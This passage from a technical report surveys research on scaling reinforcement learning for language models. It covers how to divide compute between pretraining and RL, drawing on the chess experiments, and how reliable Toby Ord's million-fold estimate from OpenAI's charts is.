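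Wilhelm and Kao found no single best model size. The best choice depended on the budget, the reward and the test, and their evidence was too limited to support much more than that. They sampled only two answers per question, and training gets a useful signal only when one is right and the other wrong. For a question that the model solves 10% of the time, that would happen only 18% of the time. Their comparison of rewards used only the 3-billion-parameter model, and the best scores lay between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a range smaller than the sampling error alone, which is about two points. They also tried to predict the reward in the runs of different sizes from the share of compute spent on weight updates, but guessing the average worked better.

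Their accounting is still useful. With a reward that a program can check, the runs that earned the most reward spent about 72% of their operations on updating the weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model judging each step of the reasoning, that share fell to about 44%, because the judge used up part of the budget. Two runs with the same total compute can therefore contain very different amounts of training. (These are shares of arithmetic, not of GPU time.)

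*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute. If these laws hold for fine-tuning language models, a developer could find the best model size for a large compute budget by running tests at several smaller budgets.

Once the model is fixed, the remaining choice is how to use the rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote the budget as a product:

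rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

With 32 problems per step, a budget of about 1.6 million rollouts allows 6,400 steps with 8 attempts at each problem, or 100 steps with 512. More attempts per problem made early progress slower but kept it from flattening as soon, so the best number of attempts rose with the budget.

On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, increasing the number of attempts per problem stopped helping at about 512, though the researchers tried up to 2,048. The limit was lower on problems that the model almost never solved, because most of the compute in very large groups of attempts went to problems that still gave no signal. It was also lower with few training problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, going from 256 attempts to 512 made the model overfit.

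On the easier problems, the extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable, so that it got the same problem right four times out of four. On the hard ones, they mainly increased the number of problems it solved at least once.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the total batch size the same. This conflicts little with the *IsoCompute Playbook*, since 32 is near the bottom of the range it covers. In both studies, a run that has stopped improving may improve again under different settings, so a flat curve is a reason to check the number of attempts before switching models.

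### How far the curves can predict

Many reports describe RL gains with a straight line on a logarithmic axis instead of an S-curve:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C ÷ Cref)

Here b is the gain from each fixed multiple of compute, and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. The line has no ceiling, but it often fits as well as an S-curve because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. The table shows the curve from the 100,000-hour run and a line through its values at 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, both as shares of the total gain.

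| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| 11,300 | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| 16,000 | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| 32,000 | 86.2% | 94.3% |
| 64,000 | 95.3% | 122.9% |

No realistic test could distinguish the two between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. They differ by 8 points at twice the compute, and the line is above the ceiling at four times.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of RL, that both forms are accurate over a short enough stretch. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both forms, and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. Both forms predicted mathematics scores well over that range but were less reliable for programming and planning tests.

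Neither the straight line nor the S-curve was more accurate overall. When the model trained only on mathematics, its later scores stayed closer to the straight line. When the training data also included programming problems, progress slowed and the S-curve was more accurate on most tests, while the straight line predicted scores that were too high. A developer can't tell from the first 200 steps which pattern the scores will follow.

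The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range predictions. For the run with programming problems, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. For the run on mathematics alone, the scores followed a nearly straight line, so the fitted S-curve put the ceiling at 100%, with half of the gain still more than a million GPU-hours away.

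A fitted ceiling also applies only to the training data used in that run. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only run reached 33.1% at step 200 and had a fitted ceiling of 36.1%. With the programming problems added, the same base model reached 46.2% at step 200, so 36.1% was not the limit of RL for this model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which links RL gains to pretraining, avoids the problem by using the straight line for most of its models. It does so because only very long runs can give a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

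Khatri and colleagues did have such a run. They fitted the S-curve to its first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. For Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, almost three times as far. An ordinary power law did much worse on the 100,000-GPU-hour run. Fitted to the same first half, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, but the real scores levelled off near 0.65.

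These predictions were for new problems from the same collection as the training set, which is the easiest case. A company's real tasks will usually differ more from its training questions. For a run that is already going well, the fits are good enough to help decide whether to double the budget, but nobody has shown that they can predict the result of spending ten times as much.

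## Splitting a fixed budget between pretraining and RL: the chess experiments

The scaling studies so far started from a pretrained model. A developer who trains a model from scratch can also put compute into more pretraining instead of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) tested this trade-off with small language models that play chess. The best splits put most of the compute into pretraining and the rest into RL, with RL's share rising from 5% at the smallest budgets to around 30% at the largest.

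### Training a chess model in three stages

Testing this on ordinary language models would be very expensive, since every data point needs its own pretraining run and RL run. It would also be hard to know how much of the reasoning the model had already seen in its pretraining text. Chess avoids both problems. Models with a few million parameters can learn to play it, and a program can check every move. The researchers also deleted every pretraining game that contained a position from the later puzzles, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

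1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection came to 54 billion tokens.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning. Each example listed several possible lines of play, including the opponent's replies, and then gave an answer. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model proposed the lines, and a chess engine chose the best one.
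3. In RL, the models practised on 62,300 puzzles with GRPO, making eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

The researchers fitted their law to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters. They tested the resulting models on 554 puzzles of medium difficulty because the stronger models were close to their best possible scores on the easy ones.

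The chess experiments measured compute in operations, counting 6 per parameter for each pretraining token and 10 per parameter for each RL token, because RL also involves generating the token and running the reference copy of the model.

### A law with two parts

The law predicts the score after RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

- R is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt.
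- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games held back from training.
- C is the RL compute, and Cref is a reference level, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ operations. The bracket counts the factors of ten between them, so it is 0 at the reference level and −1 at 10¹⁹.
- f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches at the reference level.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. g(N, T) is the slope, the score that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

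Pretraining therefore affects both the level of the score and how fast RL raises it. The straight line in log C approximates the middle of the S-curve.

The fitted form of the first part is:

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

For a model with a loss of 0.50, the exponential is 0.00162, so f, the predicted score at the reference level of 10²⁰ operations, is 0.0314 + 0.2104, or 24.2%. The paper gives no value for the constant in g, but it also fits f at other reference levels, so the difference between the scores at two levels a factor of ten apart gives the slope. The score at 10¹⁹ operations is 20.4%, so the slope is 3.8 points per factor of ten. At 10¹⁸ operations, the law predicts 24.2 − 2 × 3.8 = 16.6%.

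The same calculation for three losses gives these scores. The scores before RL come from a separate and looser fit.

| Pretraining loss | Before RL | 10¹⁸ operations of RL | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| 0.50 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 24.2 |
| 0.45 | 17.0 | 32.4 | 37.7 | 43.1 |

At 10²⁰ operations of RL, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 adds 19 points. The model with a loss of 0.50 would need about 100,000 times the RL compute to gain 19 points from RL alone, and the straight-line trend would surely have flattened by then.

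The slope depends more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. In the researchers' fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raise it by about 1.7 points, while ten times as many parameters raise it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### How well the law fits

Pretraining loss predicted the models' ranking after RL almost perfectly. The rank correlation between low loss and high score was 0.93 with 10¹⁶ operations of RL and 0.99 with 10²⁰, but it was weaker before RL. RL seems to reveal differences between pretrained models that earlier tests only partly show, so a developer who relies on those tests to choose a model may choose the wrong one.

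The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Some of that correlation may reflect how long each run lasted, because the measured slope depends on which part of the S-curve a run covers. In Pre2Post-Chess-RL's list of released runs, *Chess-RL-Models*, most of the 20-million-parameter models trained for about 5,000 steps, but the 680-million-parameter models stopped after 500 to 2,000.

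The researchers also tested the law on runs left out of the fit. It missed the scores by 1.9 points on average when they predicted the loss from the model's size and number of tokens, and by 1.0 when they used the measured loss. These errors are small, but the scores barely changed in many of the runs. The law predicts a model's final score better than its scores along the way. With the predicted loss, it followed the typical run less accurately than a horizontal line at that run's average would have.

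The error in predicting the left-out runs was 1.3 to 1.7 points when the researchers left out any of the smaller model sizes, and 4.8 points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs. Predictions for models larger than 680 million parameters should be at least that uncertain.

### More pretraining instead of RL

Each equal reduction in pretraining loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last. In the researchers' fit, the loss never falls below about 0.412, and the part above that floor shrinks by about 44% with each tenfold increase in compute, if parameters and tokens grow in the best proportion. Going from 0.55 to 0.50 therefore takes about 6 times the compute, and going from 0.50 to 0.45 takes a further 28-fold increase, approximately.

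For a model with a loss of 0.50, 10¹⁸ operations of RL raise the score from 10.4% to 16.6%. Without RL, a larger or longer-pretrained model would need a loss of about 0.452 to reach 16.6%, which would take roughly 20 times as much pretraining compute. This extra pretraining would take less compute than the RL only if the original pretraining had taken less than about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and every pretraining budget in the study was larger than that.

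For the same budget, models given some RL therefore did much better than models given none. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of RL, though, because the supervised stage artificially lowered the models' scores. Models that learned from the synthetic reasoning did worse on a single attempt than models that learned from the answers alone. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the models had to predict the opponent's replies, and a model could reason correctly about a different reply from the one in the puzzle. Some of the improvement from RL may have been recovery from this drop.

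### The best split

For the 20-million-parameter model, the researchers found the best split at each budget directly from the runs. RL's share of the compute in that split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

They then used the law to search more widely, trying about 400 ways to divide each of 260 budgets between pretraining and RL, with 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters. RL's share was about 20% when the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and rose to about 28% by the time the 680-million-parameter model did.

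At the best splits, the number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the number that minimizes loss for the same pretraining compute. A developer who plans to use RL therefore seems to need only a smaller pretraining budget, with the usual balance between model size and data.

A simple rule explains why the RL share is about this size. Suppose that ten times the pretraining compute adds *a* points and ten times the RL compute adds *b*. The split is best when one more operation would add as much in either place, which means

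a ÷ pretraining compute = b ÷ RL compute

and RL's share is then b ÷ (a + b). The fitted values give approximate figures at the reference level:

| Pretraining loss | Added by ten times the pretraining | Added by ten times the RL | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 22% |
| 0.45 | 11.3 | 5.5 | 33% |

Each rate applies at the loss given in its row. The last row is the least certain because 0.45 is so close to the floor that the rate depends heavily on the floor's exact value.

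RL's share of the budget rises because a better-pretrained model learns faster from RL, while further pretraining eventually adds less. But in every row, a tenfold increase in pretraining adds at least twice as many points as a tenfold increase in RL, so pretraining keeps the larger share.

Getting the split slightly wrong makes little difference. With the middle row's figures, giving RL 10% or 40% of the compute instead of 22% loses about half a point. Large errors are worse when RL gets too much compute than when it gets too little. Giving RL 90% loses about 10 points, while giving it only 1% loses about 4.

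The shares are measured in operations, and an RL operation takes far more GPU time than a pretraining operation. In this study, 2,000 steps of RL on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the GPUs would have run at only about 1% of their peak speed. If an RL operation costs ten times as much as a pretraining operation, a plan that uses 20% to 28% of its operations for RL spends 71% to 80% of its money on RL.

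That would be too much. When each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points, the formula b ÷ (a + b) also gives the best share of the money, whatever an operation costs in each stage. If RL operations cost more, the same share of the budget buys fewer of them. The range of 20% to 28% is therefore a rough guide to the share of spending that should go to RL.

This advice is for someone who pays for pretraining. For a company that downloads an open model, the more useful finding is that a better-pretrained model starts RL with a higher score and improves faster.

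### Why pretraining comes first

A weak model rarely earns a reward, so RL has little to learn from. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, show this in a simplified mathematical model of the same three stages. Their model makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, it succeeds 1.6% of the time by guessing and 26% of the time at 80% accuracy per decision. RL therefore makes little progress for a long time at first, and supervised fine-tuning shortens this period because it corrects every decision separately.

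A chess puzzle also requires every move to be right. At small budgets, more pretraining raises the score directly and brings the model to the point where it gets regular rewards during RL.

Pretraining also limits what RL can eventually achieve. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate this limit. It ranged from 12% to 47%, depending on the amount of pretraining, on a set that included easier puzzles, and it was higher for models with a lower loss. A developer who moves to RL too early may therefore end up with a lower limit on what RL can achieve.

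The returns to pretraining fall too, especially when the model's size stays the same. pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, a page released with the study, lists scores after supervised fine-tuning but before RL:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 0.53B | 3.0 | 21.4 |
| 20M | 5.3B | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| 20M | 53B | 10.6 | 49.8 |
| 50M | 0.23B | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| 50M | 2.3B | 14.4 | 52.5 |
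| 50M | 23B | 20.1 | 64.9 |
| 200M | 0.53B | 16.8 | 56.0 |
| 200M | 5.3B | 30.3 | 73.9 |
| 200M | 53B | 36.5 | 81.0 |

For the 200-million-parameter model, the first tenfold increase in tokens added 13.5 points to pass@1 and the second added 6.2, but the second used ten times as much compute. At some point the developer gets more from RL or a larger model than from more tokens. The 200-million-parameter model scored 30.3% with 5.3 billion tokens, while the 20-million-parameter model scored 10.6% with ten times as many tokens and about the same pretraining compute.

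These scores may slightly understate small models' performance. The researchers meant to adjust how the models encode token positions when they moved to longer texts in supervised fine-tuning, but the adjustment was not applied. Applying it later improved the scores, particularly those of the smaller models.

### One attempt or sixteen

The best split also depends on how many attempts the user can make. RL mainly raised pass@1 and did less for pass@16, where extra pretraining often helped more. For the 20-million-parameter model, increasing pretraining from 5.3 to 53 billion tokens added 3.6 points to pass@1 and 12.5 to pass@16.

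If users can check sixteen answers and keep a correct one, the developer should therefore put more of the budget into pretraining than the shares above suggest. This fits the wider evidence that RL does more to make good answers frequent than to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

### How RL changes the moves

In chess, the researchers could calculate the probability that a model assigns to every legal move, which can't be done for every answer to a mathematics problem. For each puzzle, they averaged these probabilities over 128 samples of the model's reasoning and compared the averages before and after RL. They used a 50-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens and followed it for 750 steps of RL.

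On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves more likely when they were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, RL more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, or left the correct move outside the top three and made the most likely wrong move even more likely.

On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right move remained unlikely. During RL, the right move became the most likely, but another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

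RL could make a model more likely to play a wrong move it already prefers, because the reward doesn't directly identify the best move. A model that never tries the right move on a hard puzzle gets no reward on that puzzle, but what it learns from other puzzles still changes the moves it chooses there. That may be why pass@16 improved so little, since the puzzles the model learned to solve were partly offset by others it stopped solving.

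The researchers also tested whether RL had simply sharpened the earlier probabilities, as power sampling does by raising them all to the same power. The best single power after 750 steps was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the change, so RL did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences. But a first move with a probability of 3% would appear at least once in 39% of sets of sixteen attempts, so many of the "rare" moves RL found were not new to the model.

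In their written reasoning, the models also considered more and better candidate moves, and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, and they still rarely found solutions that required a long series of correct moves.

### A check in mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for text, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, gave each the same supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, and then trained each with GRPO on about 25,000 problems.

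Copies with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter with more RL. The slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

This supports the general pattern but can't confirm the law's two parts separately. All 14 copies came from one run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so either the loss or the token count could explain both results. With only one model size, the experiment also couldn't show how the best split changes as models grow. Because most of the text was mathematical, a copy with more pretraining had also seen much more mathematics.

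### How far the numbers carry over

The exact shares probably don't apply to large language models. The biggest model in the chess study had about 1 billion parameters, and the joint law is based on models with at most 680 million. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, and every puzzle has a single correct solution that a program can check.

Data also helps more in chess than in ordinary text. The part of the loss that depends on data falls with an exponent of 0.68 in chess, compared with about 0.28 in a well-known estimate for text, so ten times the tokens shrink that part by 79% in chess but only 48% in text. If this were the only difference, a tenfold increase in pretraining would help less in text than in chess, and RL would deserve a larger share of the budget, but chess and text differ in other ways too.

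The straight line for RL also has no upper limit. For a model with a loss of 0.45, it passes 100% at about 10³⁰ operations. The scores would level off long before that, as those of the 20-million-parameter models did, so the law is most reliable within the range of compute the researchers tested.

### Other evidence on dividing the compute

The choice of pretraining data may matter more to RL than the amount of pretraining compute. Bansal and colleagues compared two ways to improve on a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning raised the pretraining compute by 20% and made the gain from RL on MATH much larger. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the original text instead quadrupled the compute. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Like the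 chess law, this result suggests that the right data does more than model size to make RL effective.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used RL to train general language models on chess, with detailed feedback on the quality of each move. All of the models levelled off far below expert strength, which the paper attributes to how little they understood chess after pretraining.

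A stage between pretraining and RL, often called midtraining, can supply what the model lacks by continuing next-token training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that including midtraining gave much better results than RL alone for the same compute. In their controlled tasks, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard for the model but not out of reach. A developer with a weak model and a fixed budget should therefore consider training on relevant text before paying for more rollouts.

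Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, took more than 100 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters through every stage of training and found that the gains from post-training can level off as pretraining and RL compute increase. The chess researchers see no conflict between this finding and their law, because if the score after RL depends on pretraining loss, and that loss falls more slowly as pretraining continues, the score will also rise more slowly.

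It is less clear whether RL's share should keep growing with the budget. In the mathematical model of Patel and colleagues, pretraining gets the largest share, while RL's share can first rise with the budget and then fall. RL should also get a larger share when the examples for supervised fine-tuning contain more errors. Their model is too simple to predict the budget at which a real developer should start cutting RL's share, but it is a reason not to assume that the rise from 20% to 28% would continue for much larger models.

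The training stages may not need to be separate. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles. They mixed the midtraining text into the last part of pretraining and kept including text during RL. To do this, they treated the model's own correct answers as additional training text, giving extra weight to correct answers on questions it rarely solved. With the same total compute across all stages, the best mixed runs beat the best runs with separate stages on both pass@1 and pass@16. The chess study considered only plans that finish pretraining before RL begins, so its best split may not be the best use of the budget.

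## Toby Ord's estimate from OpenAI's training charts

The chess models had at most a billion parameters. Companies that train frontier models publish little about how much their models improve with more RL compute. The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which he based on two charts that OpenAI showed when it launched its first reasoning models. He calculated that improving a model by as much as one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL compute. In October 2025, he predicted that RL scaling would soon stop being cheap.

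Ord's prediction about cost has held up well so far. The million-fold figure is much less reliable, and on reasonable assumptions it could be 50 times too high. Models have also kept improving without an increase close to that size.

### From a factor of 100 to a million

OpenAI published the first chart in September 2024 with o1. One panel shows accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic, and Ord read each as covering a factor of about 100. His argument then goes as follows:

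1. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%.
2. With 100 times the RL compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far.
3. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL takes twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the compute.
4. An increase in RL compute is therefore worth its square root in inference compute. Ten times the RL gives about the same gain as three times the inference.
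5. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites Jones (2021) and Epoch AI for the estimate that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference.
6. Matching it through RL takes 1,000 squared, or a million times more RL compute.

Ord checked the fourth step against OpenAI's next model, o3. A chart in o3's launch video shows o1's training increasing by a factor of 1,000 and o3's by a further factor of 10. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over the full 10,000-fold increase, close to the rate in the o1 chart. On OpenAI's charts of score against answer length, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score.

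*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) confirms that OpenAI used ten times more training compute for o3. A better base model probably doesn't explain the improvement from o1 to o3, since oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists almost the same pretraining loss for both. But OpenAI also used RL to teach o3 to use tools, so the two models differ in more than the amount of RL.

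Ord found the same threefold gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests. This is weaker support because he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He inferred from the gap that GPT-5 probably used ten times as much as o3.

### How far to trust the million

The factor of 10,000 is about right if Ord read the axes correctly. Accuracy can't pass 100%, though, so a percentage point gained near the top may mean more than one gained in the middle. A common correction is to measure progress in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. The table shows how much more RL compute the climb from 20% to 80% would take if progress is measured in percentage points or in log-odds.

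| Chart | Rise shown | Counted in points | Counted in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3 | 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the RL | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

The missing axis numbers matter more, because if the RL panel for o1 covered a factor of 30 instead of 100, the same improvement would take only about 500 times the compute. A misreading that large is unlikely, since the o3 chart gives a similar rate.

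The step from 10,000 to a million is harder to defend. Jones studied programs that play the board game Hex, and it isn't clear that language models trade training for inference at the same rate. Small errors in the exchange rates also change the result a lot, because the rates are multiplied together in an exponent. Ord's million is 10 to the power of 2 × 1.5 × 2, where the first 2 is the number of factors of ten in a GPT generation, 1.5 converts pretraining to inference, and the last 2 converts inference to RL. If the two exchange rates were 1.2 and 1.8 instead, the result would be about 21,000.

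A single mathematics test also misses much of what improved between GPT generations. GPT-4 had more knowledge than GPT-3 and wrote better, and an AIME score measures neither improvement. Conversely, RL can teach a model to operate software that it would otherwise misuse, no matter how long it reasoned.

Both charts also reflect OpenAI's training recipe and base model at the time. In open experiments, better recipes have raised the maximum gain from RL, and in the chess study RL improved models faster when they had more pretraining. A developer with a better base model and recipe in 2026 should therefore expect a different curve from o1's.

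### Why the early increases were cheap

Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold by October 2025, while the total cost of training had at most doubled. This was possible because RL started as a tiny part of the total. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, then ten times more RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplies by |
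|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

The top row is Ord's illustration of the change from o1 to o3, in which the total training cost rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Getting the same gain from inference would have meant tripling the cost of every answer, so RL was good value. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL spending makes the total 5.5 times as large, and this multiple approaches ten as RL's share of the total grows.

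Another million-fold increase is out of the question. Ord used the example of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. Multiplying that by a million would mean replacing every GPU with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. (Starting from parity, the exact multiple is about 500,000, which hardly helps.)

Expensive RL can still be worth buying if the model will be used heavily. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on RL. Increasing RL tenfold would cost another $900 million. By Ord's estimate, the developer could get the same gain by making every answer three times as long. If answers at their present length would cost $450 million over the model's lifetime, tripling their length would also add $900 million. RL is cheaper for a model used more heavily than that. If the developer had spent only $1 million on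 RL so far, the break-even lifetime cost of answers at their present length would be $4.5 million.

Ord notes that frontier companies already spend more on running models than on training them. Once RL passes parity, the next tenfold increase is a major investment for those companies, but his own exchange rate doesn't show that it would be a bad investment.

### One bit per answer

Earlier that month, Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, had given a reason to expect RL to be inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Identifying one token in a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of that information. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

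With a right-or-wrong reward, RL supplies at most one bit of information for a whole answer. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so RL supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token, a 30,000th of what pretraining supplies. If an agent writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, RL supplies about a three-millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

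A reward carries its maximum of one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it carries 0.08.

Ord called these figures limits on what a model could learn. A reward for partial success can carry more information than a pass or fail, and much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

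One reader pointed out that this argument doesn't fully explain the charts. If RL always needs 30,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its curve should start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Ord agreed that the explanation didn't quite fit, and he suggested a fix. During R1-Zero's training, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the longer answers alone halve the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute.

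Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many factors of ten as pretraining. The reader guessed that the true multiple was between 1.5 and 2. That would reduce the million-fold increase to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, which is still very large for a developer already at parity.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, at first accepted Ord's reasoning but found it hard to reconcile with how well RL works. RL can produce large gains in a few hundred steps, and sometimes noticeable ones in ten, which pretraining could never do. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he argues that the few bits of information a model gets from RL all concern success at the task, while most of the bits from pretraining concern something else. As evidence, he says training a model on its own successful answers works less well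 than RL, even though such training gives feedback on every token.

Millidge calls the explanation speculative, but it fits the experiments in which updating only 196 numbers gave one model most of the benefit of full RL training. It also implies that the few bits RL provides can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task, but can't teach it a language. The developer first has to bring the model close through pretraining or midtraining.

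Ord guessed that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, so new models would show fewer unexpected abilities in areas they weren't trained on. Millidge agrees that RL doesn't generalise very far. He adds that pretraining doesn't either, and only seems to because ordinary text covers so many tasks. But in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he said that some generalisation from RL was already visible in practice. The open mathematics experiments support Ord more, since their gains were mostly limited to mathematics.

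### Crediting the longer answers

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to make use of much longer answers. Ord counts these two gains separately. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. The figures are in percentage points.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers |
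|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

Longer answers account for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. On the MATH problems they used up to 30 times as many tokens.

Several readers objected to treating this as a limit of RL. One asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model with 100 times the inference compute. It almost certainly couldn't. In DeepSeek's tests, voting over 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely improved its results, even though this used more tokens than R1 did.

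Ord agreed that RL makes long answers useful, but replied that someone still has to pay for them every time the model answers, so a company can't use RL to escape rising inference costs. That is a fair point about costs, but a buyer deciding whether to apply RL to a base model should credit RL with the whole gain and count the extra tokens as part of its cost.

The extra cost may also shrink over time. Another reader pointed out that a developer can filter the long answers and train later models on them, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into six smaller models. OpenAI also reports that o3, which was trained with more RL than o1, performed better at the same cost and speed.

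Ord doubted that customers would pay for much longer answers. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and 1,000 times more inference would cost them $1,000 a day at current prices. He thought few consumers would pay more than $10. A critic answered that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable jobs. Ord accepted that some industrial users, such as programmers, might pay far more. He also assumed that efficiency gains cut the cost of inference about threefold a year, so after about six years 1,000 times more inference would cost what people pay now.

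### RL's share of training compute

Few developers say how much of their compute goes to RL, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Model or company | Date | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | 1% | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | xAI chart without numbers |
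| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Late 2026 | About 800% | SemiAnalysis estimate |

The 3.75% figure for R1-Zero is roughly 100,000 GPU-hours of RL divided by DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Measured in operations, the share is about ten times smaller, at 0.4%. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, since the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The RL run took about 1.3 × 10²², by the rough count used earlier to compare training costs. RL can therefore cost as much as pretraining with only a tenth of the arithmetic. Ord's cost argument depends on RL's share of spending, but published charts don't always make clear whether they show spending or operations.

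The last row comes from the SemiAnalysis estimate that the two companies use 55% of their compute for post-training and RL and 7% for pretraining. The 55% includes other kinds of post-training and covers whole companies, so the RL share for any one model may be much lower.

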